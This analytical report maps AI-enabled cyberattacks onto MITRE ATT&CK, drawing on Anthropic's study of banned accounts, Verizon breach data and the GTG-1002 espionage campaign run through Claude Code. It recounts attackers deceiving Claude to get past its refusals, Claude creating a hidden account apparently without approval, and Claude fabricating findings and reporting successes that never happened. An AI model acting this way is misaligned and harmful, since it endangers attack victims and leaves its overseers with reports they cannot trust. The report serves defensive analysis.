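# AI agents as cyber attackers: the evidence across MITRE ATT&amp;CK tactics and how to prepare

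## ATT&amp;CK, AI agents and degrees of autonomy

A computer intrusion is a chain of actions. An outsider finds a way into an organisation's network, works out what is there, gets hold of passwords, moves from machine to machine and finally steals, alters or destroys something. AI models now help attackers with many of these steps and sometimes carry them out. Comparing such cases requires a common vocabulary for the steps, and security researchers often take theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of how attackers behave. ATT&CK is short for "adversarial tactics, techniques and common knowledge". MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue.

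### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK grew out of an exercise in FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a working part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to catch them. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in, and wanted to know how well they could detect what came next. Both teams needed a list of what real attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013, when it dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and later added Mac and Linux machines, cloud services, mobile phones and industrial control systems. Phones and industrial systems have their own tables. The table for ordinary company networks and cloud services is called Enterprise, and most of the AI cases belong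 there.

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an intrusion. A technique is a catalogued way of achieving that aim, with its own ID number, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. A procedure is what a particular attacker did in an observed case. For example, the aim of stealing passwords falls under the tactic Credential Access. Copying them out of a computer's operating system is a technique, the sub-technique specifies where in the system they were stored, and the way one named espionage group copied them is a procedure. The same action can fall under different tactics depending on its aim, so deleting files counts as evading defences when intruders do it to cover their tracks, and as Impact when they do it to hurt the files' owner.

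MITRE bases ATT&CK mostly on public reports of real incidents, which keeps it close to what defenders are likely to face. However, Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. A method missing from ATT&CK may therefore be one that nobody has publicly reported yet, and new ways of attacking will tend to appear in it late.

The Cyber Kill Chain, an older scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven successive stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It appeals to defenders because blocking any one stage may stop the attack. Strom and colleagues find such models useful for an overview but too coarse to show which individual actions an attacker takes, how one leads to the next, or which defences would catch them. *A Framework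 for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, combines the two schemes, using the kill chain for the stages and ATT&CK for the detail. Many writers also use "kill chain" loosely to mean the whole course of an attack.

### The fourteen tactics of version 18

Version 18 of ATT&CK was current from 28 October 2025 to 27 April 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History*. Its Enterprise table has 14 tactics. The version still matters because Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned. The phrases below follow MITRE's one-line definitions. MITRE has since withdrawn Defense Evasion, so the phrase for that tactic follows its old definition, which is still on a page of CISA, the US government's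 cybersecurity agency.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Get tools, accounts and other resources ready |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection |
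| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn what the network contains |
| Lateral Movement | Go from one compromised machine to others |
| Collection | Gather the data worth taking |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines and direct them |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

An office burglary can involve all of these tactics. Suppose a gang wants an accountancy firm's client files. One member watches the building for a week to learn when the cleaners arrive (Reconnaissance). The gang buys a matching uniform and rents a van (Resource Development), and a man in the uniform walks in behind the evening crew (Initial Access). He hands the night porter a forged work order, and the porter carries it out, much as a computer runs malicious code (Execution). He tapes the latch of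 a back door so that he can return tomorrow (Persistence) and swaps his visitor's badge for a supervisor's, which opens more rooms (Privilege Escalation). The uniform helps him avoid notice, and he has turned a corridor camera to the wall (Defense Evasion).

He takes a bunch of keys from a desk drawer (Credential Access). He finds the archive on a floor plan (Discovery) and uses the keys to get from reception to the accounts room and then the archive (Lateral Movement), where he fills a box with files (Collection). Throughout, the ringleader directs him by radio from the van (Command and Control). He gets the box out through the loading bay (Exfiltration). Before he leaves, he puts a new padlock on the archive and pins up a demand for money (Impact).

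Real intrusions rarely follow the order of the table's columns. O'Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi* notes that attackers use the tactics in different orders depending on the target and on their own skills and resources. An attacker who already has access can also skip some tactics.

MITRE has since split Defense Evasion into two tactics in version 19, released on 28 April 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Stealth covers hiding and looking normal, and Defense Impairment covers breaking the defender's security tools. In the burglary, the uniform falls under Stealth and the camera under Defense Impairment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* quotes MITRE's Kat Self explaining that attackers evade defences throughout an attack, so evasion was never a goal in the way that getting in or staying in is.

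The current version, 20, dates from 13 October 2026. It keeps the 15 tactics and has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Version 18 had 216 and 475. Stealth now has the ID number that Defense Evasion used, which can mislead readers of older studies because version 18 figures for that ID include attacks on security tools, which version 20 figures exclude.

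### Agents, scaffolds and who makes the decisions

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools and uses the results to choose its next step. The scaffold, which is the code and tools around a model, makes it an agent by letting it act over many steps.

The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs an action, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the action on a computer and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop can run for hours. A scaffold may also store notes for the model, divide work among several copies of it, or pause at set points until a person approves. The same model can therefore give advice in one scaffold and carry out an attack in another, so we can infer little about how an attack ran from which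 model the attacker used.

Three degrees of autonomy are enough to sort the public cases. In an AI-assisted intrusion, people carry out the attack and use AI for tasks such as writing a deceptive email or repairing malware. In an AI-operated intrusion, an AI agent carries out most steps, while people choose targets or approve key decisions. In a fully autonomous intrusion, an AI agent carries out every step after launch without any human decisions.

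The scale measures only the decisions humans make after launch, so an attack can be fully autonomous even if a person chose the victim beforehand. It does not measure skill. A fully autonomous attack can be clumsy and fail at the first defence it meets, while a first-rate espionage service can be behind an attack that is only AI-assisted.

Some intrusions are hard to place between the second and third degrees. If a person approves every AI proposal without reading it, the intrusion is still AI-operated, though it differs little from a fully autonomous one. Published accounts also use "autonomous" more loosely than this report does. Guru and colleagues apply the word to agents that execute large parts of an attack, but this report classes such an attack as AI-operated if people still chose the targets along the way or approved the important steps.

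### Uplift in skill, uplift in speed and scale

Autonomy is how much of the work the AI does itself, while uplift is how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two types of uplift. Capability uplift raises attackers' skill, so more people can mount sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift lets attackers carry out attacks they could already mount, but faster and against more victims.

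An intrusion at a Mexican water utility illustrates the first. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* reports that attackers with no demonstrated expertise in operational technology, the computers that run pumps and valves, used AI to identify and pursue a path toward those systems within hours of entering the office network. The attackers may have had expertise they didn't show, and they never got through to the control systems, but finding the path would normally take someone who knows what such equipment looks like. On throughput, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes research from around the August 2026 Black Hat security conference, which found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face.

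If AI mostly makes attackers faster, the familiar protections remain the right ones, and the difficulty is applying them quickly enough. If it makes attackers more skilled, organisations that skilled attackers have always ignored may have to expect skilled attacks.

In practice the two overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI is a collapse in the time and expertise needed for the hardest stages of an attack. For example, an expert can take months to find a zero-day, a software flaw exploited before its maker has a fix. If AI cut that to an afternoon, a government agency with a hundred researchers would mostly work faster, while a small criminal group would gain an ability it never had. They therefore focus on bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most effort or fail most often, because making an already easy stage easier changes little.

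### What ATT&CK and ATLAS record about AI

MITRE ATT&CK already lists obtaining AI tools as an attacker technique. The entry, T1588.007 ("Artificial Intelligence"), belongs to the Resource Development tactic, as do acquiring malware and stolen certificates. The cases listed under it differ considerably. APT28, a Russian espionage group, deployed malware that queries a language model for commands to run on the victim's machine. In the 2025 Poland Wiper Attacks, the attackers used a model to write a custom script. In a campaign that Anthropic uncovered, the attacker obtained access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to support intrusions.

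In March 2026, MITRE created a second ATT&CK entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), under Reconnaissance. It describes attackers who ask chatbots to find and summarise public information about a target, and lists the North Korean group Kimsuky and the Iranian group APT42 as users. For both entries, MITRE warns that most of the activity happens out of the victim's sight. Preventive controls therefore do little against it, and defenders have to watch for later stages of the attack.

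Version 20 went further, adding techniques that MITRE labels AI-focused and AI-enabled, as well as an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The entries record that an attacker had AI and what it was for, but contain much less about how far the AI acted alone. Two intrusions can therefore have the same listed techniques even if one took many more people to run. Guru and colleagues found no ID in version 18 for an AI that orchestrates an attack.

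The ATT&CK entries above cover AI as an attacker's tool, while MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems themselves. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that older security models remain essential but do not fully capture the new routes of attack that AI creates. One ATLAS technique is poisoning an agent's context, which means planting misleading material in what the agent reads or remembers. The division between the two catalogues is becoming less clear. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a commercial study guide, Rees lists prompt injection among the additions in ATT&CK version 20. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads.

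Since October 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique, according to its *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Claims about AI attackers would often be clearer with these labels.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Company misuse reports come from the firms that run the models, which can see what attackers typed and what the model produced, including preparations that no victim could observe. But these firms see only their own customers, and only the ones they catch. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they measured, and state that their risk scores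 do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Reports like this are good evidence of what help attackers ask for, but poor evidence of how common AI use is among attackers or how often it helps them succeed.

Incident investigations start from the victim and can establish what happened against real defences. How much they reveal about the AI depends on whether investigators happen to recover records of its use. In the water utility case, according to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, the industrial security firm Dragos reviewed more than 350 recovered items, mostly AI-generated scripts and logs of the attackers' exchanges with the models. Investigators without such logs have to guess from traces. MITRE's entry for the destructive program LazyWiper attributes it to a language model because of nonsensical comments in the code, which is reasonable but much weaker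 evidence than a transcript. Even a thorough investigation covers only one case, probably an atypical one, since careful attackers leave less behind.

Controlled tests have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Researchers choose the model and the target, repeat the attempt and count the successes. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. Cyber ranges are more realistic because an agent has to string many steps together on a simulated network. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI. All of these show what a model can do under test conditions, not whether criminals are doing it. Results overstate an agent's ability when a range has no active defenders and understate it when the scaffold is poor. They also become outdated quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly offered speed and scale,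 after an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. That conclusion was reasonable for that model but is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In scenario-based threat modelling, experts describe a specific, possible future attack step by step, often using ATT&CK techniques as the steps, and judge its likelihood, its harm and the best countermeasures. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar when they asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks, though they concede that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. Experts writing a scenario have to state which step they expect AI to make easier, and by how much, so others can dispute the estimate. But they base their judgments of what is plausible on misuse reports, investigations and tests, so a scenario that agrees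 with those sources does not confirm them.

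## What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that attackers had run largely through its coding agent. Analysts at the research firm Forrester wrote in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that Anthropic would ideally have mapped the campaign to a framework like ATT&CK. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues published such a mapping for 832 banned accounts and an interactive table called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

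### Choosing and coding the accounts

Anthropic banned these accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyberattack rules in its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and through investigations by its threat intelligence team. For each account, the team wrote a summary of what the user had done, picked out the techniques in it and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

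The 482 probably include sub-techniques, since version 18's Enterprise table has far fewer full techniques than that. Counting both, the table has 691 entries, so the accounts between them touched at most 70% of it. (A few of the 482 come from ATT&CK's separate table for phones, which supplied about 1% of the observations.)

Each observation appears to mean that one account used one technique at least once. The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 techniques per account. A user who asked once about disguising malware would therefore count the same as one who worked on it for a month, so the figures show how many users wanted help with something, but not how much help they got.

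The sample includes only accounts with enough detail, so it favours users who did a lot and did it openly. Attackers who split a job into innocent-looking pieces, or spread it over several AI services, are less likely to be in the sample. Those who run downloadable models on their own machines cannot be in it. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one criminal group can hold several accounts.

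### Mostly preparation, rarely movement inside a network

| What users sought AI help with | ATT&CK level | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities | Technique | 69% |
| Developing malware in particular | Sub-technique | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or information | Technique | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | Technique | 55.9% |
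| Disabling or weakening security tools | Technique | 54.9% |
| Hiding code inside legitimate programs | Technique | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement, by any method | Tactic | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of the people behind the accounts wanted help building tools. Users wrote and refined malware, then tried to make it harder for security software to recognise. The figure for evading defences is high partly because Defense Evasion was a broad tactic in version 18 of ATT&CK. MITRE has since split it in two.

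Work inside a victim's network was much rarer. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it for the remote-login and file-sharing services that intruders often use to get from one machine to the next. Impact and Exfiltration each made up 2.8% of observations, Privilege Escalation 2.4% and Lateral Movement 0.7%. Guru and colleagues also found few attacks on cloud infrastructure or Active Directory, the system that manages users in most Windows networks, although both are common targets in real intrusions.

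They conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages and less once they have to adapt to a live network. That is plausible, but the bans would produce some of the same pattern. Anthropic bans users when it catches them, so someone caught writing malware in the first week can't ask Claude about lateral movement in the third. Users may also have used another model for the later steps, or done them by hand, after Claude refused to help.

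The number of techniques is also a poor guide to how far an attack got. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced operation. But a single password-stealing program can involve many techniques, because it disguises its code, reads saved passwords, gathers files and sends them out. Writing such a program involves Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Collection and Exfiltration, even if the writer never enters anyone's network. This may be why more than half of the accounts had help with collecting data from a computer, while so few had help with moving between computers.

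### A small shift between the two half-years

The most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and the median was 16 in both halves. Guru and colleagues do report what they call a subtle shift. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's shorter summary of the study, goes further and concludes from the account discovery and phishing figures that attackers are increasingly using AI deeper in the attack life cycle. This conclusion relies heavily on small changes. If they are relative, as the wording suggests, a technique that came up 100 times in the first half would come up 109 times in the second. The longer study also describes the tilt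 towards early stages as stable over the whole year.

Guru and colleagues argue that the techniques growing in use imply that the attacker is already inside a network. This is true when a user asks for help with a live system, but people also write account discovery and exfiltration into malware before they have a victim. The shift is in the direction one would expect as AI agents improve, but these numbers alone are weak evidence for it.

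### How the ARiES score works

To compare accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES. It is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) is about the user. It covers how clear the malicious intent is, how skilled the user seems, what threat intelligence suggests about them and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) is about the AI, although in most risk formulas the word refers to the victim. It covers how far the model can help with the requested harm and how the user reaches it. Claude Code and the API, which lets other software call the model, score highest because they make it easier to automate actions.
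- Impact (up to 30 points) is about actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and by Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that screen what users do.

Classic risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack cannot succeed if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to find users who deserve attention even if one part is missing or unknown. They give two examples of users whom multiplication would score as zero. One is an inexperienced user with no bad intent who stumbles into making a working exploit that spreads by itself. The other has obvious bad intent and builds working malware that has no known victim yet.

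A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose account A belongs to a skilled malware author with no known victims, and account B belongs to a clumsy fraudster who has done minor damage.

| | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Account B | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

The last column shows the product of the parts after each is divided by its maximum, so account B gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 out of 100. Multiplying the parts ranks the fraudster above the malware author, and adding them reverses the order. Adding makes more sense for a company that wants to stop the malware author before there is a victim.

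However, very different people can get the same total. A curious student with no bad intent (0 points for Threat) also scores 56 with the full 35 for Vulnerability and 21 for potential Impact. An average of these scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each part contributed.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues sort the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second, or 1.7 times the earlier share. They present these figures with the claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing and that their actions carry higher risk. The percentages are relevant only to the second part, because a larger share of a selected sample doesn't measure how many attackers there are.

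Almost all of the accounts above the line were medium risk. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon's annual study of security incidents, used an earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts up to February 2026. Less than 1% of them, or at most seven accounts, were high or critical risk.

The line between low and medium also falls near the middle of the distribution, so a small change in scores can move many accounts across it. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would increase the share of accounts above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%.

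Scores could have risen that much without any change in the users. The Vulnerability part depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's models improved during the year, so the same request may have scored higher in 2026 than in 2025. That would be a reasonable result, since a better model helps attackers more, but it isn't evidence that the attackers changed. Better detection, which Guru and colleagues concede may have contributed, could also have raised scores by catching serious users whom Anthropic would have missed earlier.

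They report that the requests themselves became more operational, which supports the view that the change is real. In the second half, they saw more specialists building exploitation tools and remote-control malware, and more users of low or moderate skill working on live operations. They say the growth is concentrated among accounts that used AI for activities such as lateral movement, copying stored passwords out of a system, and web shells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server.

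Lateral movement can explain only part of the rise. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, an increase of 22.6 percentage points would be about 94 accounts, but only 54 used AI for lateral movement in the entire year. Some of the rise is probably real, but it does not show a 1.7-fold increase in dangerous attackers.

### Lateral movement, skill and breadth

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted the score nearly as well. They conclude that the users who get the most from AI use it for hands-on work inside a network, not only for preparation.

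This finding is partly circular, because the risk scoring gives lateral movement one of its highest weights. Even without that weight, a user who is already inside someone's network shows clearer intent and is more likely to have a victim than one who is only writing code, and so scores higher on both Threat and Impact. Some of the supporting figures also rest on very few cases. The use of remote services was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample, but fewer than 12 accounts used them at all.

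A user's technical skill and number of techniques predicted much less. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that skill can account for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7%.

Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it to check whether it determined the ranking. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). According to Anthropic, the least-skilled users had help with about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled with about 20. The interface they used made no measurable difference to the risk, and 80% of the users misused Claude Code.

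The company argues from this that security teams can no longer judge how dangerous attackers are by their skill or the variety of their methods. The data are consistent with that, but the correlations might also be weak because all 832 users had already done enough to earn a ban. Correlations shrink when a sample leaves out one end of the range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it predicts much less about who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

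The measure of skill is also rough, because Claude graded it from users' prompts and tool use, and someone who lets an AI do the expert work can look more skilled than they are. Finally, the study has no comparable scores from before attackers had AI, so it cannot show that skill and breadth used to be better guides.

### What Verizon's breach data add

The Verizon team had long doubted that attackers' use of AI would measurably affect real incidents. It worked with Anthropic to test this, and its report adds a measure of how unusual the requested techniques were and a comparison with actual breaches.

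The team judged how rare a technique was by counting the known malware and hacking tools that use it in MITRE's list. Techniques with fewer examples were considered rarer. For the AI-assisted techniques in Anthropic's data, the median was 55 examples. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one example or none, such as tampering with the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

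Verizon concludes that AI is mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders already know how to detect. As the report acknowledges, however, a completely new method could not have shown up as new, because Anthropic matched everything to ATT&CK entries.

A technique can also be familiar to defenders and still hard for a beginner. Plenty of known malware hides its code inside legitimate programs, but writing such code takes skill. A novice who gets it from an AI model gains a new ability, even though security companies have seen the trick hundreds of times. Verizon similarly writes that AI puts known techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers.

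The comparison with breaches is the closest this evidence comes to measuring results. Among the techniques users wanted AI's help with to get into a network, phishing made up 44% and exploiting software vulnerabilities 32%. Verizon compared these figures with its own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from before November 2025. The share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that phishing accounted for 16% of breaches, the same as the year before.

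Attackers often ask AI for help with phishing, but there is no sign that phishing now starts a larger share of breaches. The Verizon team suggests that AI may help weaker groups write decent English without making their emails much more successful. The team adds that its data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI might help more. Phishing's share could also have stayed stable because AI increased every kind of attack by about the same proportion.

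Vulnerability exploitation did grow, and it began 31% of the breaches, making it the most common way in, ahead of stolen credentials at 13%. The Verizon team is concerned that attackers also seek AI help with exploitation, but the breach data do not show whether AI caused the growth. The team also warns that its assessment could be obsolete by publication because AI is changing so quickly.

### The missing entry for orchestration

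According to Guru and colleagues, all 13,873 observations fitted into ATT&CK, but the most dangerous users were dangerous because their AI linked the stages of an attack, decided where to go next or acted without a person, and version 18 has no ID for any of these behaviours. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. It received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used at least that many.

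MITRE's own entry for that campaign shows the problem. According to the introduction, Claude Code agents carried out the operations with minimal human involvement. The table below it lists separate techniques, such as scanning, account discovery, data collection and obtaining AI tools. One note in the table mentions that the AI collected data without human direction, but the ID next to it, Automated Collection, would apply equally to a simple script. Software that compares intrusions by their IDs therefore can't detect that an AI did most of the work, even though this is clear to anyone who reads the page.

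Security teams use ATT&CK technique IDs to compare attackers and set priorities. Suppose two groups use the same 16 techniques, but one has an agent that gets from the first stolen password to the customer database in an hour, while the other takes two weeks. The two groups would have identical IDs, even though the first group's victim has far less time to react. Guru and colleagues therefore want MITRE to add categories that apply across the existing tactics and describe autonomous and decision-making behaviour.

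MITRE has reasons to hesitate before adding orchestration as a technique. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a note from a security company, points out that ATT&CK catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the actions stay the same. ATT&CK's techniques have also never described how a human team divides its work. And a victim can see that somebody copied a database, but usually not whether a person or a model directed the copying, so an entry for orchestration would often depend on logs from AI companies. MITRE already has entries for obtaining AI tools and querying chatbots, which victims rarely see, so this difficulty doesn't rule out an entry. Still, it might be more practical to record each campaign's degree of autonomy instead.

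The evidence that orchestration separates the worst attackers from the rest is also limited in this study, since it comes mostly from one group, GTG-1002. ARiES does not separately score how far the AI acted alone, and GTG-1002 would have scored high for Impact anyway because it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further operations from the following six months, under the title "From assistant to orchestrator", by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such operations are.

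In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that they were talking with MITRE about how ATT&CK could change. The AI-related techniques that MITRE added in October may be a partial response. However, ATT&CK's release notes show no increase in the number of Enterprise tactics, so there is no new tactic for orchestration. Rees singles out the addition of prompt injection, which is a different problem from a model that runs an attack.

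## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, a group known as GTG-1002 tried to spy on roughly 30 organisations, using Claude Code for most of the hands-on work. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. It did not name the victims. GTG-1002 later received the maximum risk score in Guru and colleagues' study.

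Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. An automated detector flagged the activity, and staff investigated. Over the next ten days they banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

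### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did nearly everything in the first, which falls mostly under Resource Development in ATT&CK. They chose the targets and built a scaffold that kept track of each attack, assigned tasks to several copies of Claude and connected those copies to ordinary security tools. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this scaffold was the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. The attackers also misled Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse harmful requests.

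The second phase was Reconnaissance. Claude examined several targets at once, kept separate records for each and catalogued hundreds of services that might have weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions it also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems, which ATT&CK counts as Discovery. Klein says Claude then returned its list and did not continue until a person had reviewed it.

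Initial Access came in the third phase. Claude looked for a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and reported the results. A human operator read the report and approved the break-in, and Claude carried it out. In Anthropic's example, the operator decided whether to break in after Claude had already chosen and tested the method.

In the fourth phase, which covers Credential Access and Lateral Movement, Claude collected login details from the victim's systems, worked out which systems each login gave access to, and used them to get further into the network. People reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

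Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service (Collection). In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude also creates a hidden account for later use (Persistence), apparently without asking anyone. A person then approved what to take out of the network (Exfiltration). It isn't clear how much that approval controlled, because in the example Claude downloads the full results before the person reviews them. Under MITRE ATT&CK's interpretation, Claude was gathering the data in one place before the theft, which would make the approval meaningful. If the download had already gone to the attackers, the person was only choosing what to keep.

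The sixth phase was record-keeping, which Claude did throughout. Its notes let operators resume an attack after an interruption or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that GTG-1002 gave other teams its access to some victims to continue the spying. Those teams may not have used Claude, so banning the accounts would not have removed them from the victims' networks.

By the definitions in this report, the campaign was AI-operated, since people chose the targets and approved the key steps. Others have classified it differently. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the label "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in its headline. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute, describes it as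 "fully automated". But Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had deliberately avoided calling it fully automatic, because the attackers still needed a human operator.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. "Tactical" here refers to carrying out the attack, not to ATT&CK's tactics, so the estimate largely excludes strategic decisions about what to attack and how far to go.

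According to Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Claude automated about 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and people reviewed its output and directed it in the remaining 10 to 20%. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or explained how it divided the work into tasks.

Suppose an attack consists of 50 tasks, and people perform six of them: they choose the target, approve the break-in, approve the use of stolen passwords, allow access to two sensitive systems and decide which data to take. The AI does the other 44, or 88%, but people make every decision about whether the attack should go ahead and could stop it at any of those six points. Six is a realistic number, since Anthropic estimates in a shorter summary with the same title as its report that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points.

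The percentage also depends on how finely we divide the work into tasks. If one of the AI's 44 tasks was scanning 20 machines, we could also count it as 20 tasks. The AI's share of the same work would then be 63 out of 69 tasks, or 91%.

The figure is even higher when measured by time instead of tasks. Anthropic's report gives durations for two examples, and the last column below compares the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.

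| Part of the attack | Claude's work | Human review | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

By this measure, Claude did at least 95% of the work in these two examples. But neither measure appears to include the time people spent building the framework, which could have taken weeks.

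The attackers controlled whether each stage went ahead, but Claude decided much of what happened within it, including important choices such as which weaknesses to pursue, which systems to explore and which records looked valuable. An operator who spends two minutes on a summary can judge only what Claude has put in it.

Anthropic treats the campaign's speed as proof that people were not directing each step. Its summary first gave a rate of thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing instructions. But an ordinary script can also send requests that quickly, so the speed shows that the campaign was automated but not how much Claude decided.

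The estimate of labour saved is probably more useful to defenders than the percentage. Graham and Klein both think one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, although Graham calls this preliminary. If they are right, a spy agency could attack many more organisations with the same staff, which is throughput uplift. The case is much weaker evidence of capability uplift, because GTG-1002 was well-resourced and skilled enough to build the framework. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks of this kind, but no such group was involved here.

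### What Claude's errors cost the attackers

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also reported successes that had not happened. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for the labs, argues that this checking slowed the campaign and remained a practical barrier to attacks run without people.

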